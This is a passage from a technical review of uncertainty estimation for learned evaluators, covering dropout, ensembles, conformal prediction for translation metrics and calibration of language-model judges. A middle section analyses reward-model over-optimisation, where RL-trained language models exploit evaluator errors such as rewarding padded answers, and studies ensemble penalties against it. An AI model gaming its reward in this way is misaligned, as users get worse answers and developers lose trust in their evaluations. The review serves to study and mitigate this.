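With artificial data, researchers know which inputs are unfamiliar to the model and what the correct answers are. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained small networks to predict a wavy curve from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points. The training inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. A good method should give higher uncertainty inside this gap and beyond the ends of the data.

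They compared dropout with two Bayesian methods. One was a neural network whose weights they sampled from an approximate posterior, which takes far more computation than dropout. The other was a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs and becomes less certain as the distance from the training data grows. With a single training point, a prior variance of 1 and noise variance σ², its remaining variance at distance *d* is

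1 − exp(−*d*²/ℓ²) / (1 + σ²),

where the length-scale ℓ determines how quickly the similarity fades. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the uncertainty about the curve is also 0.05 at the training point itself. It rises to 0.80 one length-scale away and to 0.99 two length-scales away.

More data improved the predictions of all three methods. The 95% bands of both Bayesian methods were narrow near the data and widened in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout bands had nearly the same width everywhere. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout bands widened by about the same amount near the data and far from it.

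A two-dimensional version of the comparison used training points from outside a circle. The surface inside the circle had ripples that were absent from the training data. The Gaussian process was uncertain inside the circle. Dropout had large errors there, but its variance was the same as outside.

These results agree with the theorem in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, which rules out extra dropout variance in such a gap for networks with one hidden layer. Djupskås and colleagues used two hidden layers, and the second did not solve the problem in their experiments.

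Combining networks trained from different random starts did help. Over 100 starts, the mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156, so the random start had a large effect on accuracy. Each dropout network still gave bands of nearly constant width. But when Djupskås and colleagues combined the predictions of several networks, the bands widened in the gap and beyond the data, because the networks differed most there. The shape was even closer to the Bayesian one when they trained the networks without dropout, which is essentially a deep ensemble without the noise term.

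The experiments used tiny networks and one dropout rate, 0.15, and Djupskås and colleagues say more tests are needed before rejecting dropout altogether. Distance from the training data is also easier to define for a one-dimensional curve than for the texts a translation metric scores. Two texts can use different words but have similar representations in the network, or use similar words but pose very different translation problems.

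Bands may also widen out of domain and still be too narrow. In Chavare's crash study, the ensemble's bands widened for unusually thick steel but still missed about a third of the positions. Ensemble disagreement can thus be a useful warning about unfamiliar inputs even when the interval is the wrong size.

### Selecting the outputs that an evaluator overrates

When developers train a language model against a reward model by reinforcement learning, the language model becomes more likely to give answers that score highly, and its answers gradually become less like those in the reward model's training data. This shift depends on the reward model's own mistakes, unlike a change from news to talks, because an undeserved high score makes an answer more likely just as a deserved one does. After a certain point, the reward can keep rising while people like the answers less, which researchers call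 over-optimisation.

Selecting answers by their scores can make calibrated intervals miscalibrated, even when the text is of a familiar kind. Suppose the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. Intervals that extend 1.64 to either side of the score contain the true quality of 90% of all answers. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, its score is on average 3.55 above the mean. Half of that is error, so the reward model overrates the answer by 1.77 on average. The same intervals contain the true quality of only 43% of answers selected this way.

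Intervals stay correct after selecting answers for high scores if they are correct at every score level, which requires the evaluator to pull extreme scores towards the average. Training on squared error encourages this for text like the training data, but not for answers that appear only after optimisation.

An ensemble reduces the problem to the extent that its members make different errors. In the same example, let the developer select by the average score of five reward models, each with a total error variance of 1:

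| Selection by | Amount of overrating | True quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five, with 80% of the error variance shared | 1.55 | 1.85 |
| Five, with no shared error | 0.46 | 2.29 |

The ensemble removes about three quarters of the overrating when its members' errors are independent, but about an eighth when they share most of their error.

### Penalising disagreement during training

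The usual protection against over-optimisation is a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the quantity to maximise is

*r*(*y*|*x*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)),

where *r* is the reward, π is the probability that the current model gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the current model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is substantial. If it has become half as likely, the logarithm is −0.69 and the penalty turns into a bonus.

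Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, argue that this can fail to discourage a poor answer that the reward model overrates. Training can still sample the answer after it has become less likely, but the penalty for it is then weak or negative. They therefore subtract a second penalty, proportional to the spread *u* of an ensemble's rewards for the answer. Suppose one answer has a mean reward of 3 and a spread of 1.5, and another has a mean reward of 2.5 and a spread of 0.3. If the penalty equals the spread, the second answer scores higher, at 2.2 compared with 1.5.

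Their ensemble consists of five low-rank adapters on one language model. They found that ordinary adapters did not give satisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspect that the members were too similar. Each adapter has two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and *B* starts at zero. Every adapter therefore leaves the model unchanged at first, and training then makes only limited adjustments.

To make the members differ, Zhai and colleagues stack the *A* matrices of all five adapters and add a training term that favours a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. The term divides this sum by the matrix's overall size so that simply enlarging the weights doesn't increase it. With five adapters of rank 8, the stacked matrix has rank 8 if the adapters are identical and up to 40 if they work in different directions. If the non-zero singular values are equal, the ratio is the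 square root of the rank, so it rises from 2.8 at rank 8 to 6.3 at rank 40.

### Does disagreement rise as the model moves away?

Zhai and colleagues trained one language model against the ordinary ensemble and another against the diverse one, and tracked each ensemble's spread as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. The ordinary ensemble's spread rose quickly up to a divergence of about 50, which made it hard to separate good answers from the over-optimised ones that appeared at divergences of roughly 50 to 100. The diverse ensemble's spread rose more gradually throughout. Disagreement within both ensembles therefore increased as the answers became less familiar, which is what users of ensembles hope for.

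A rising spread is only indirect evidence about errors. The two language models produced different answers, so the curves do not compare the ensembles on the same text. Zhai and colleagues also do not report how closely the spread followed the reward model's error on individual answers.

They judged over-optimisation with a "gold" reward model, a separate evaluator that stands in for people. For summaries of Reddit posts, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained against a reward model with 350 million, and the gold model had 6 billion. Four training runs gave the following pattern:

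| Training signal | Ensemble's own reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of the diverse ensemble | Higher | Fell after a point, with clear over-optimisation |
| Mean reward minus the uncertainty penalty | Lower | Better overall, without over-optimisation |

Averaging over members was therefore not enough, even with the diverse ensemble, and the improvement came from the penalty. The full method reached a clearly higher gold reward than ordinary training against a single reward model, both for these summaries and for a question-answering task with 7-billion-parameter models. However, the ordinary method used a fully fine-tuned reward model, so the two set-ups differed in more than the penalty.

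The gold models limit what the experiments can show about people's preferences. In the summary task, Zhai and colleagues used the gold model to relabel the training preferences, so its judgement was correct by definition. In the question-answering task, the gold model was trained on the same collection of human preferences that the reward model's data came from, plus a second dataset. If both models learned the same mistake from those preferences, both would give high scores to answers that exploit it.

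### Useful penalties without calibrated intervals

The penalty's success is little evidence that the intervals are calibrated. The developer multiplies the spread by a freely chosen coefficient, so halving every spread and doubling the coefficient would give exactly the same training signal. The penalty needs larger spreads on overrated answers, but it doesn't depend on the intervals' coverage.

The diversity term makes the width even harder to interpret. The developer sets its strength, and a stronger term can push the members further apart even if the preference data stay the same. The spread then reflects this setting as well as what the data leave uncertain, much as dropout's spread depends on the dropout rate. Zhai and colleagues also compute the spread from the rewards of single answers, which can include offsets that don't affect preferences. During training, they subtract the average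 spread of earlier answers, which removes a constant excess but not one that varies from prompt to prompt.

Zhai and colleagues do report an ECE for the reward models on familiar test data, but the values are hard to use. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the ECE was 0.515 for a single reward model, 0.496 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.485 for the diverse one. Their accuracies were 68.5%, 71.0% and 72.0%, respectively. An ECE near 0.5 would normally mean very poor calibration, and the values in *RewardUQ* are below 0.1. The high values are probably due to how the ECE is defined. Zhai and colleagues sort the pairs into bins by the difference between the rewards of the chosen and the rejected answer. If that difference keeps its sign, the reward model is right about every pair in some bins and wrong about every pair in the others. The observed accuracy in a bin is then 100% or 0%, so predicted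 probabilities close to 50% give an error close to 0.5 however well they match people's choices.

The penalty also discourages unfamiliar answers whether they are good or bad. Zhai and colleagues name this as a limitation, particularly for good answers that differ only slightly from familiar ones. A larger coefficient prevents more exploitation of the reward model but also keeps the language model closer to answers it could already give.

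Errors shared across an ensemble are a more serious limit. If five members have all learned to overrate long answers, they will all give a padded answer a high reward, and a penalty on disagreement will not remove its advantage. Training will then favour padding over other tricks on which the members disagree. Optimisation against an ensemble can therefore concentrate on the errors that its spread is least able to reveal.

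Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run tend to share mistakes, which suggests that this happens in practice. They conclude that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it. Separate pretraining runs give more varied members, but repeating pretraining is far too expensive for most developers. The adapters of Zhai and colleagues are much cheaper because training adjusts only 1.25% of the 7-billion-parameter model's parameters. However, all five adapters depend on one pretrained model and one set of preferences, and the diversity term cannot correct a mistake that comes from either.

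## Can recalibration or conformal prediction repair the intervals?

Recalibration and conformal prediction both use held-out human scores to correct the width of the intervals. Conformal prediction raised the coverage of COMET's 90% intervals to about 90% for Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, but only by making them seven to eight times as wide. Neither correction adds information about which scores are wrong. Even when coverage averages 90%, it can be much lower for some translations, and conformal prediction's coverage guarantee no longer holds when new translations differ from the held-out ones.

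### Rescaling the variance

Affine recalibration, which Glushkova and colleagues applied to COMET, replaces each variance σ² with

*a*σ² + *b*.

The constant *b* adds the same variance to every translation, so it can restore the noise term that UA-COMET omits, along with the average size of the shared error. The constant *a* rescales the spread, so it can capture errors that grow with the spread. All intervals have the same width if *a* is zero, and each is √*a* times its original width if *b* is zero.

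In an invented example, the dropout spread is 0.05 for half of the translations and 0.15 for the other half. The mean squared error against human scores is 0.25 in the first half and 0.31 in the second. The dropout variances of the two halves differ by 0.02 and their squared errors by 0.06, so *a* should be 3. Multiplying by *a* raises the variance in the first half from 0.0025 to only 0.0075, so most of the correction comes from *b*, which adds the remaining 0.2425. The 90% intervals now extend 0.82 to either side in the first half and 0.92 in the second, instead of 0.08 and 0.25.

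Glushkova and colleagues choose the two constants by minimising the expected calibration error (ECE). In the example, the ECE barely distinguishes the correct constants from *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.28, which ignore the spread. If errors are normal within each half, both choices have an ECE of almost zero.

Levi and colleagues multiply every standard deviation by a single factor, chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood. The square of the best factor is the average ratio of squared error to estimated variance. On image data, they found that this worked about as well as much more complex methods and was less prone to overfitting. But their networks predicted their own variance, which already included the noise term. The variances in the example lack a constant noise term, and multiplying them cannot replace it. The best factor there is 7.5, and the resulting 90% intervals contain 78% of the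 human scores in the first half and almost all of them in the second.

### Relabelling the confidence levels

Rescaling the variance still assumes a normal distribution, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) points out, but isotonic regression, which Kuleshov and colleagues recommend, does not. For each held-out item, it takes the predicted probability of a score at or below the human one. It then fits a rising curve that maps each probability to the share of items with a probability that low or lower. If only 80% of human scores lie below the predicted 95th percentile, the method relabels that percentile as the 80th.

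Kuleshov and colleagues tested their recalibration method on eight small datasets. It reduced the calibration error of an approximate Bayesian neural network on all eight, from an average of 0.125 to 0.030, where the error is the sum of squared gaps between expected and observed confidence levels. For Bayesian linear regression, the error rose slightly on two datasets. The method needs enough held-out data from the same distribution as the new data.

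COMET's dropout intervals may be too narrow for the basic version of Kuleshov and colleagues' recalibration method. If errors are typically 5.4 times the standard deviation, as the earlier estimate suggests, the true 95th percentile lies about 8.9 standard deviations above the mean. Standard computer arithmetic rounds the cumulative normal probability at that point to exactly 1, so the method can't distinguish between scores that far out. Kuleshov and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this problem by fitting the curve to the error divided by the standard deviation. Glushkova and colleagues chose affine recalibration because it was much simpler and gave a low ECE.

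### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction sets the width for one chosen confidence level. It starts from any stated half-width δ, the distance from the score to either end of the interval. For dropout and ensembles at the 90% level, δ is 1.64 times the spread. The widely used split version has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* human-scored translations that the evaluator did not train on.
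2. For each one, divide the size of the error by the stated half-width: *s*ᵢ = |*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ| / δᵢ.
3. Sort these ratios and take the *k*th smallest, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted share of misses. Call this ratio *q̂*.
4. For each new translation, multiply the stated half-width by *q̂*.

With 99 held-out translations and a level of 90%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so *q̂* is the 90th smallest ratio. Suppose it is 8. For a new translation with a score of 0.3 and a spread of 0.1, the original interval runs from 0.14 to 0.46. Its half-width grows from 0.16 to 1.3, so the new interval runs from −1.0 to 1.6.

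This works because the new translation's ratio, although unknown, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the other 99, if the new translation is no different in kind from the others. The interval contains the human score if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Adding 1 to *n* matters most for small samples. With fewer than nine held-out translations, no finite 90% interval has this guarantee, and a 95% interval needs at least 19.

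### What the guarantee promises

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state the guarantee as

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the human score) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the held-out and new examples would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. The upper limit also requires that no two ratios be equal. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the method requires no assumptions about the model. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that even if the stated half-widths are random noise, the final intervals will still have the right coverage, but they will be useless.

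The 90% coverage is an average over possible held-out samples, and a developer has only one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) states that when the data are independent draws, coverage varies across samples according to a beta distribution. With 99 held-out translations, true coverage is between about 83% and 95% most of the time. With 999, the range is 88% to 92%. Zerva and Martins consider about 1,000 examples reasonable for most purposes.

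### The multipliers for COMET

Zerva and Martins applied split conformal prediction to the five kinds of COMET interval described earlier. The table shows the results at the 90% level. The widths come from the 2023 preprint, where the multipliers were slightly different (for example, 8.01 for dropout and 7.06 for the ensemble).

| Method | Multiplier *q̂* | Coverage afterwards | Average width afterwards |
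|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.08 | 90.0% | 2.63 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.99 | 91.3% | 3.07 |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 1.28 | 89.9% | 2.30 |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 1.11 | 89.9% | 2.49 |
| Quantile regression | 1.29 | 90.2% | 2.41 |

Affine recalibration had left dropout and the ensemble at 66% coverage in the same study. But Zerva and Martins split the 2020 data at random, so theory already predicted coverage near 90%, and the result doesn't show that the same multipliers would work on the next year's translations. The ensemble's extra 1.3 points may come from a small departure from exchangeability, because the held-out samples drew equally from all language pairs while the coverage figure gives more weight to pairs with more segments.

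The multipliers for dropout and the ensemble exceed the factors of 5.4 and 4.4 estimated earlier for normal errors, because some translations have a very small spread but an ordinary error. Their large ratios push the multiplier up for every translation. The invented example with spreads of 0.05 and 0.15 shows the effect. Its original intervals contain 24% of the human scores, which would imply a factor of 5.5, but conformal prediction needs 7.8:

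| Rule | Half-widths in the two halves | Average half-width | Coverage in the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original intervals | 0.08 and 0.25 | 0.16 | 13% and 34% |
| Multiply by 7.8 | 0.64 and 1.92 | 1.28 | 80% and almost 100% |
| Add 0.71 | 0.79 and 0.96 | 0.87 | 89% and 91% |
| Same width for all | 0.87 and 0.87 | 0.87 | 92% and 88% |

Intervals made by multiplying the half-widths are 47% wider on average than intervals that ignore the spread. Based on the spread, errors in the second half should be three times as large as in the first, but they are only about 11% larger. The multiplier preserves that exaggeration.

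The third row uses a different conformal score, |*y* − *ŷ*| − δ, and adds the score's 90th percentile to every half-width. The guarantee still holds, and Angelopoulos and Bates describe the same kind of addition for quantile regression. Adding may often work better than multiplying for dropout and ensembles, which lack a constant noise term, but Zerva and Martins tested only multiplication.

### How wide are the repaired intervals?

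Ensemble intervals had a smaller multiplier than dropout intervals but were still wider after scaling, because they were wider to begin with. Heteroscedastic regression had the narrowest intervals in the preprint. The 2024 version, which shows widths only in charts, favours quantile regression at levels of 80% and above.

Zerva and Martins did not compare the five methods with intervals of constant width. If errors were normal and had the mean squared error of about 0.415 that Zerva and colleagues found for plain COMET, intervals 2.1 wide for every translation would have 90% coverage. Those intervals would be narrower than the average interval from any of the five methods. This estimate is rough, because the mean squared error comes from another study and real errors are not exactly normal. Even so, dropout and the ensemble may well have produced wider intervals than a method that ignored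 their spread, as in the invented example.

All these intervals are wide. Annotators' scores are standardised, so their standard deviation should be about 1 or less. If human scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a single interval 3.3 wide, centred on zero, would contain 90% of them without any evaluator. The ensemble's intervals are only 7% narrower than that, and dropout's are 20% narrower. Much of the width comes from noise in the annotators' scores, as with the other methods fitted to direct assessments.

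Zerva and Martins suggest using the multiplier to choose between uncertainty methods, since methods with a low multiplier tended to have a higher correlation between uncertainty and error. But the multiplier also depends on the size of the stated widths, so halving every width doubles it without making the widths less informative. Dropout had a higher multiplier on BLEURT than on COMET (38.7 versus 8.08), but also a higher correlation (0.29 versus 0.04). The average width after conformal prediction is a safer guide for comparing methods on the same evaluator, because halving the stated widths doesn't change it.

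### What average coverage hides

Coverage of the dropout intervals varied widely between language pairs when all 16 shared one multiplier. If the errors divided by interval width are normally distributed, Tamil–English, which had the lowest coverage, needed a multiplier of about 10, while English–Chinese, which had the highest, needed only 5.6.

Learned widths did not always prevent such gaps. Direct uncertainty prediction had the lowest coverage of any method on any pair, 78.6% for Pashto–English. Heteroscedastic regression was the most even:

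| Method | Lowest and highest coverage, one multiplier | Lowest and highest coverage, one per language pair |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.9% to 98.3% | 89.0% to 91.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 82.5% to 99.1% | 88.3% to 90.9% |
| Heteroscedastic regression | 86.2% to 94.3% | 88.4% to 90.6% |
| Direct uncertainty prediction | 78.6% to 97.2% | 87.7% to 90.8% |
| Quantile regression | 79.3% to 99.0% | 88.0% to 91.0% |

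Zerva and Martins also grouped the dropout results by other features. Coverage was fairly even across sentence lengths and levels of grammatical complexity, but it fell for translations with the smallest spread, as it does in the first half of the invented example. It dropped below 50% for translations with quality scores of −1.5 or lower.

The two versions of the study describe that last figure differently. The preprint grouped translations by human score, while the 2024 version refers to predicted quality. Grouping by human score makes even perfect intervals look bad. For example, assume normal errors, a mean squared error of 0.415 and a correlation of 0.44 between predicted and human scores, close to the averages that Zerva and colleagues found for COMET. Perfect 90% intervals would then contain only about 30% of human scores at −1.5. If the study instead grouped translations by predicted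 quality, coverage under 50% is a real failure, and it affects the translations an editor most needs to catch.

### A separate multiplier for each group

The remedy is to divide the held-out data into groups and repeat the conformal steps within each. A new translation gets the multiplier of its own group. With one multiplier per language pair, the dropout intervals that were too narrow for Tamil–English widened, raising coverage from 80.9% to 90.1%, and those that were too wide for English–Chinese narrowed, lowering coverage from 98.3% to 89.0%.

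To apply Mondrian conformal prediction to a continuous feature such as predicted quality, Zerva and Martins sort the held-out translations by that feature and divide them into bins of at least 100. In the 2024 study, this method raised coverage to about 90% in the bins with low predicted quality and in those with low spread.

The preprint had tried to do the same for human scores, with less success. A new translation has no human score yet, so the researchers had to guess its bin from the predicted score. Coverage for the worst translations rose but stayed far below 90%, and the very best ones had a similar problem.

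Separate multipliers also need more human scores. With only about 100 scores in a bin, true coverage can be between roughly 83% and 95%. A developer who wants 1,000 scores for each of 16 language pairs needs 16,000, or 80,000 if each pair is divided into five quality levels with 1,000 scores for each level. Where coverage is already even, splitting the scores into smaller samples can make it slightly worse, as Zerva and Martins found for some groups under direct prediction and quantile regression. They recommend checking for uneven coverage first.

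### What happened when the data differed

Giovannotti tested a case where exchangeability is in doubt. The data were mostly Wikipedia sentences and covered six language pairs, and three annotators rated each sentence. The evaluator worked without reference translations. Giovannotti measured uncertainty as the distance from each new example to its nearest neighbours in the training data.

The method builds a whole distribution, which gives intervals at every coverage level instead of just one. It takes each held-out error, rescales it by the difficulty of the new translation relative to the held-out one, and adds it to the new score. The middle 90% of the resulting values is the 90% interval, which can be longer on one side of the score than the other.

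The organisers of the shared task had already divided the data into training, validation and test sets. For Estonian–English, the ratings in the training and test sets had visibly different distributions. Giovannotti shuffled all the data and divided them again at random, then compared the ECE with that of a fixed-width baseline:

| Language pair | Conformal, shuffled | Baseline, shuffled | Conformal, original division | Baseline, original division |
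|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.021 | 0.139 | 0.038 | 0.066 |
| English–Chinese | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Romanian–English | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.075 |
| Estonian–English | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| Sinhala–English | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| Nepali–English | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.052 |

On the original division, the conformal method's average ECE doubled from 0.016 to 0.032, and the baseline did better on three of the six pairs. An average gap of 3 percentage points is still small, but these sets came from the same source and the same annotation project. The gap could be much larger after a move from news to medical abstracts. The ECE also averages over all levels, so the gap at 90% may have been larger or smaller.

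Better calibration did not help identify bad translations. When Giovannotti used the distributions to find the worst tenth of translations, the conformal method and the baseline did about equally well on every language pair. The intervals were wide here too. For Estonian–English, the shuffled 90% intervals averaged 2.33 on the standardised scale, or about 55 points on the original 0–100 scale.

### Weighting the held-out scores

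If the developer knows how new texts differ from the held-out ones, weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed it in 2019. Each held-out example receives the weight

*w*(*x*) = (probability of *x* among new texts) / (probability of *x* among held-out texts).

The method sorts the ratios as before, then adds up their weights until they reach 90% of the total, which includes the new text's own weight. The ratio at that point becomes the multiplier.

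Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-out translations are news and 100 are talks, but users will score equal numbers of each. A news item then has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a talk has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Let errors be normal, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on news and 0.9 on talks, and give every interval the same width. For a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction sets the half-width to 1.04, which covers only 83% of the new mixture. Weighting raises the half-width to 1.25 and restores 90% coverage. The weighted half-width is estimated less precisely, because the 1,000 weighted scores are equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted ones.

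The guarantee requires that only the mixture of texts change, not how they are scored. If new annotators are harsher, the same translation gets a lower score, and reweighting the old scores can't correct that. The held-out data must also contain some texts of the new kind, because reweighting can't replace missing examples. Developers rarely know the probabilities of whole texts, but they can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old texts from new ones. Errors in these estimates weaken the guarantee.

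Language models trained against a reward model are unusual because the developer can compute the weights exactly, from the probability of each answer before and after training. But the weights can be far too uneven to use. At a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 50, where over-optimised answers began to appear in the experiments of Zhai and colleagues, a typical new answer has a weight of about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹. The weights of 1,000 answers from the starting model add up to about 1,000 on average, so the new answer accounts for far more than a tenth of the total and its 90% interval is infinitely wide.

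More recent work tries to handle shifts that are harder to describe. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) combined conformal prediction with a search for the nearest held-out examples, but they applied it to text generation rather than scoring. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* measures how far coverage departs from the beta distribution when the data are not independent draws from one distribution. A simpler option for a developer moving an evaluator to a new domain is to have people rate about 100 randomly chosen outputs from that domain and repeat the ordinary conformal steps with those ratings.

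## Do repeated samples or panels of language-model judges give calibrated intervals?

A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to grade outputs, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Asking one judge repeatedly, or asking several models, produces a spread of scores, but neither spread is a calibrated interval on its own. Repeated samples mainly show the judge's randomness, and panel members often make the same mistakes. Conformal prediction with human scores can raise coverage to about 90%, but the intervals often span at least half the rating scale.

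### Three ways to get several scores

Monte Carlo dropout is rarely an option for such judges. Language models usually run without dropout, and many users can only send prompts to a company's model, not change how the network runs. Few can afford to train five copies. They vary other things instead:

| What varies | What the differences measure | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words in repeated samples | The judge's own randomness | Errors that it makes every time |
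| Wording of the prompt | Sensitivity to the instructions | Errors that occur with any wording |
| The model, in a panel | Disagreement between models | Errors that the models share |

The last column corresponds to the shared error that cancels out of an ensemble's spread.

The spread of repeated samples also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Suppose a judge gives a rating of 4 with 80% probability and 3 with 20% at a temperature of 1, so its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.40. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and the standard deviation falls to 0.24, although the judge has no more information about the answer. At a temperature of zero, it gives 4 almost every time. Temperature therefore affects the spread much as the dropout rate does in Monte Carlo dropout.

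### What repeated samples show

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 outputs per task ten times each. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. They describe how much a mean would change if the same judge scored the outputs again, not how well the judge agrees with people.

An interval for a system's true average also has to allow for the judge's errors. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of a system's answers, the system's true accuracy is 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives an interval that includes uncertainty about both acceptance rates, which are estimated from human-labelled answers.

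For single verdicts, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated sampling with two confidence measures that need less computation. Seven language models judged whether students' science answers met a requirement, and the researchers checked the verdicts against human labels. For repeated sampling, they sampled each verdict five times and used the majority's share of the votes as the confidence. The other two measures were the confidence the models stated, from 1 to 10, and the probability they gave to the word "yes" or "no".

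All five samples agreed 89.5% of the time, so average confidence was about 97%, but average accuracy was only about 74%. The gap matches the expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.229. Even if every divided vote had been wrong, about one in six unanimous verdicts would have been wrong too. Token probabilities had a similar ECE of 0.235, which is unsurprising because both methods measure how consistently the model prefers one verdict. Stated confidence did better, with an ECE of 0.166, and needed one run instead of five.

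Stated confidence, the better measure, was still only moderately useful. With the larger models, it selected 31% of the verdicts on one dataset while keeping errors to 10%, but only 4% on another. Repeated sampling never selected more than 0.4%. These results concern yes-or-no verdicts, so they do not measure the coverage of an interval around a rating.

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) also found that a trained confidence estimator met targets for agreement with people more reliably than token probabilities or simulated annotators. In that paper, "coverage" means the share of items the judge keeps instead of passing on, not the share of human scores inside an interval.

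### Conformal intervals for one judge

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, directly tested intervals around ratings from GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They ran each judge once per output and recorded the log probability of each possible rating. They then used nine conformal methods to turn these values into 90% intervals for the human score.

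One test used 1,600 summaries, each scored on four criteria by averaging three people's ratings. Another used four sets of about 200 reasoning answers. Both tests repeatedly split the data at random, using half to set the intervals and half to check them. The table gives the range of results across judges and criteria or datasets for three of the methods. These are conformal quantile regression (CQR); R2CCP, which divides the scale into bins and predicts a probability for each; and CHR, which estimates quantiles from a histogram.

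| Method | Coverage, summaries | Width, summaries | Coverage, reasoning | Width, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 91–94% | 0.98–2.87 | 95–97% | 2.97–3.83 |
| R2CCP | 89–91% | 0.61–2.62 | 84–88% | 1.59–2.96 |
| CHR | 80–91% | 0.61–2.41 | 69–82% | 1.22–2.66 |

A scale from 1 to 5 is only 4 points wide, so CQR achieved its high coverage on reasoning by including most of the possible ratings.

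Sheng and colleagues suggest the small datasets caused the low coverage on reasoning. But small samples alone should only make coverage vary more between random splits, so with an average of 69%, one of the conditions for the conformal guarantee probably failed. One possible cause is that the same examples were used to train the interval predictor and to set the final width, which would also explain why R2CCP's coverage rose with more calibration data.

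Moving the ends of the intervals to possible ratings, for example from 2.2–3.9 to 2–4, improved coverage. In one reasoning test, this raised coverage from 86.0% to 95.5% with no change in average width.

### Correcting a judge that is consistently wrong

Repeated samples can miss the human score because a judge can repeat the same error. If a judge usually gives a fluent summary a 3 and people give it a 5, more samples will mostly be 3s. When rating the fluency of summaries, the three judges' raw scores were wrong by 1.5 to 2.0 points on average. The midpoints of the R2CCP intervals, which came from the same judges' rating probabilities, were wrong by less than 0.5, so using human scores had corrected most of the error.

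Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used a simpler conformal method that centers each prediction set on the judge's raw score. They tested four judges on 240 outputs from the same collection of summaries. Coverage was 93–100% at a 90% target, but the prediction sets contained 2.8 to 5.0 of the five possible ratings on average. For fluency, GPT-4o mini's sets averaged 4.99 ratings. R2CCP's fluency intervals for the same model were 0.92 points wide, probably because R2CCP could learn that nearly all the summaries were fluent.

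Gupta and Kumar report a rank correlation of 0.58 between the size of a set and the judge's error when they pool all judges and criteria. Within single criteria, the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.34.

They also found that different judges often gave large sets to the same documents, and concluded that set size measures how hard a document is to judge. A simpler explanation is that the judges gave those documents similar scores. Their method allows the same maximum error for every output scored by one judge on one criterion, so set size depends on how close the score is to either end of the scale. If the maximum error is 2, the set for a score of 3 contains all five ratings, but the set for a score of 5 contains only 3, 4 and 5.

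Wide intervals also occur when a judge evaluates answers about images. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), R2CCP reached 90.0% coverage with an average interval width of 3.05.

### Different models, the same mistakes

A panel can reveal errors peculiar to one model, but it helps less the more often its members are wrong together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

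Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to what a judge does. They measured each model's error as its rating minus a human rating, and these errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. Part of this correlation comes from the human ratings, because an unusually harsh one makes every model look too generous.

Language-model judges can even share the confident mistakes of a different kind of evaluator. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that such an evaluator had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. The human raters may have disagreed on some of these cases.

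### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

If *k* judges have errors of equal size and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

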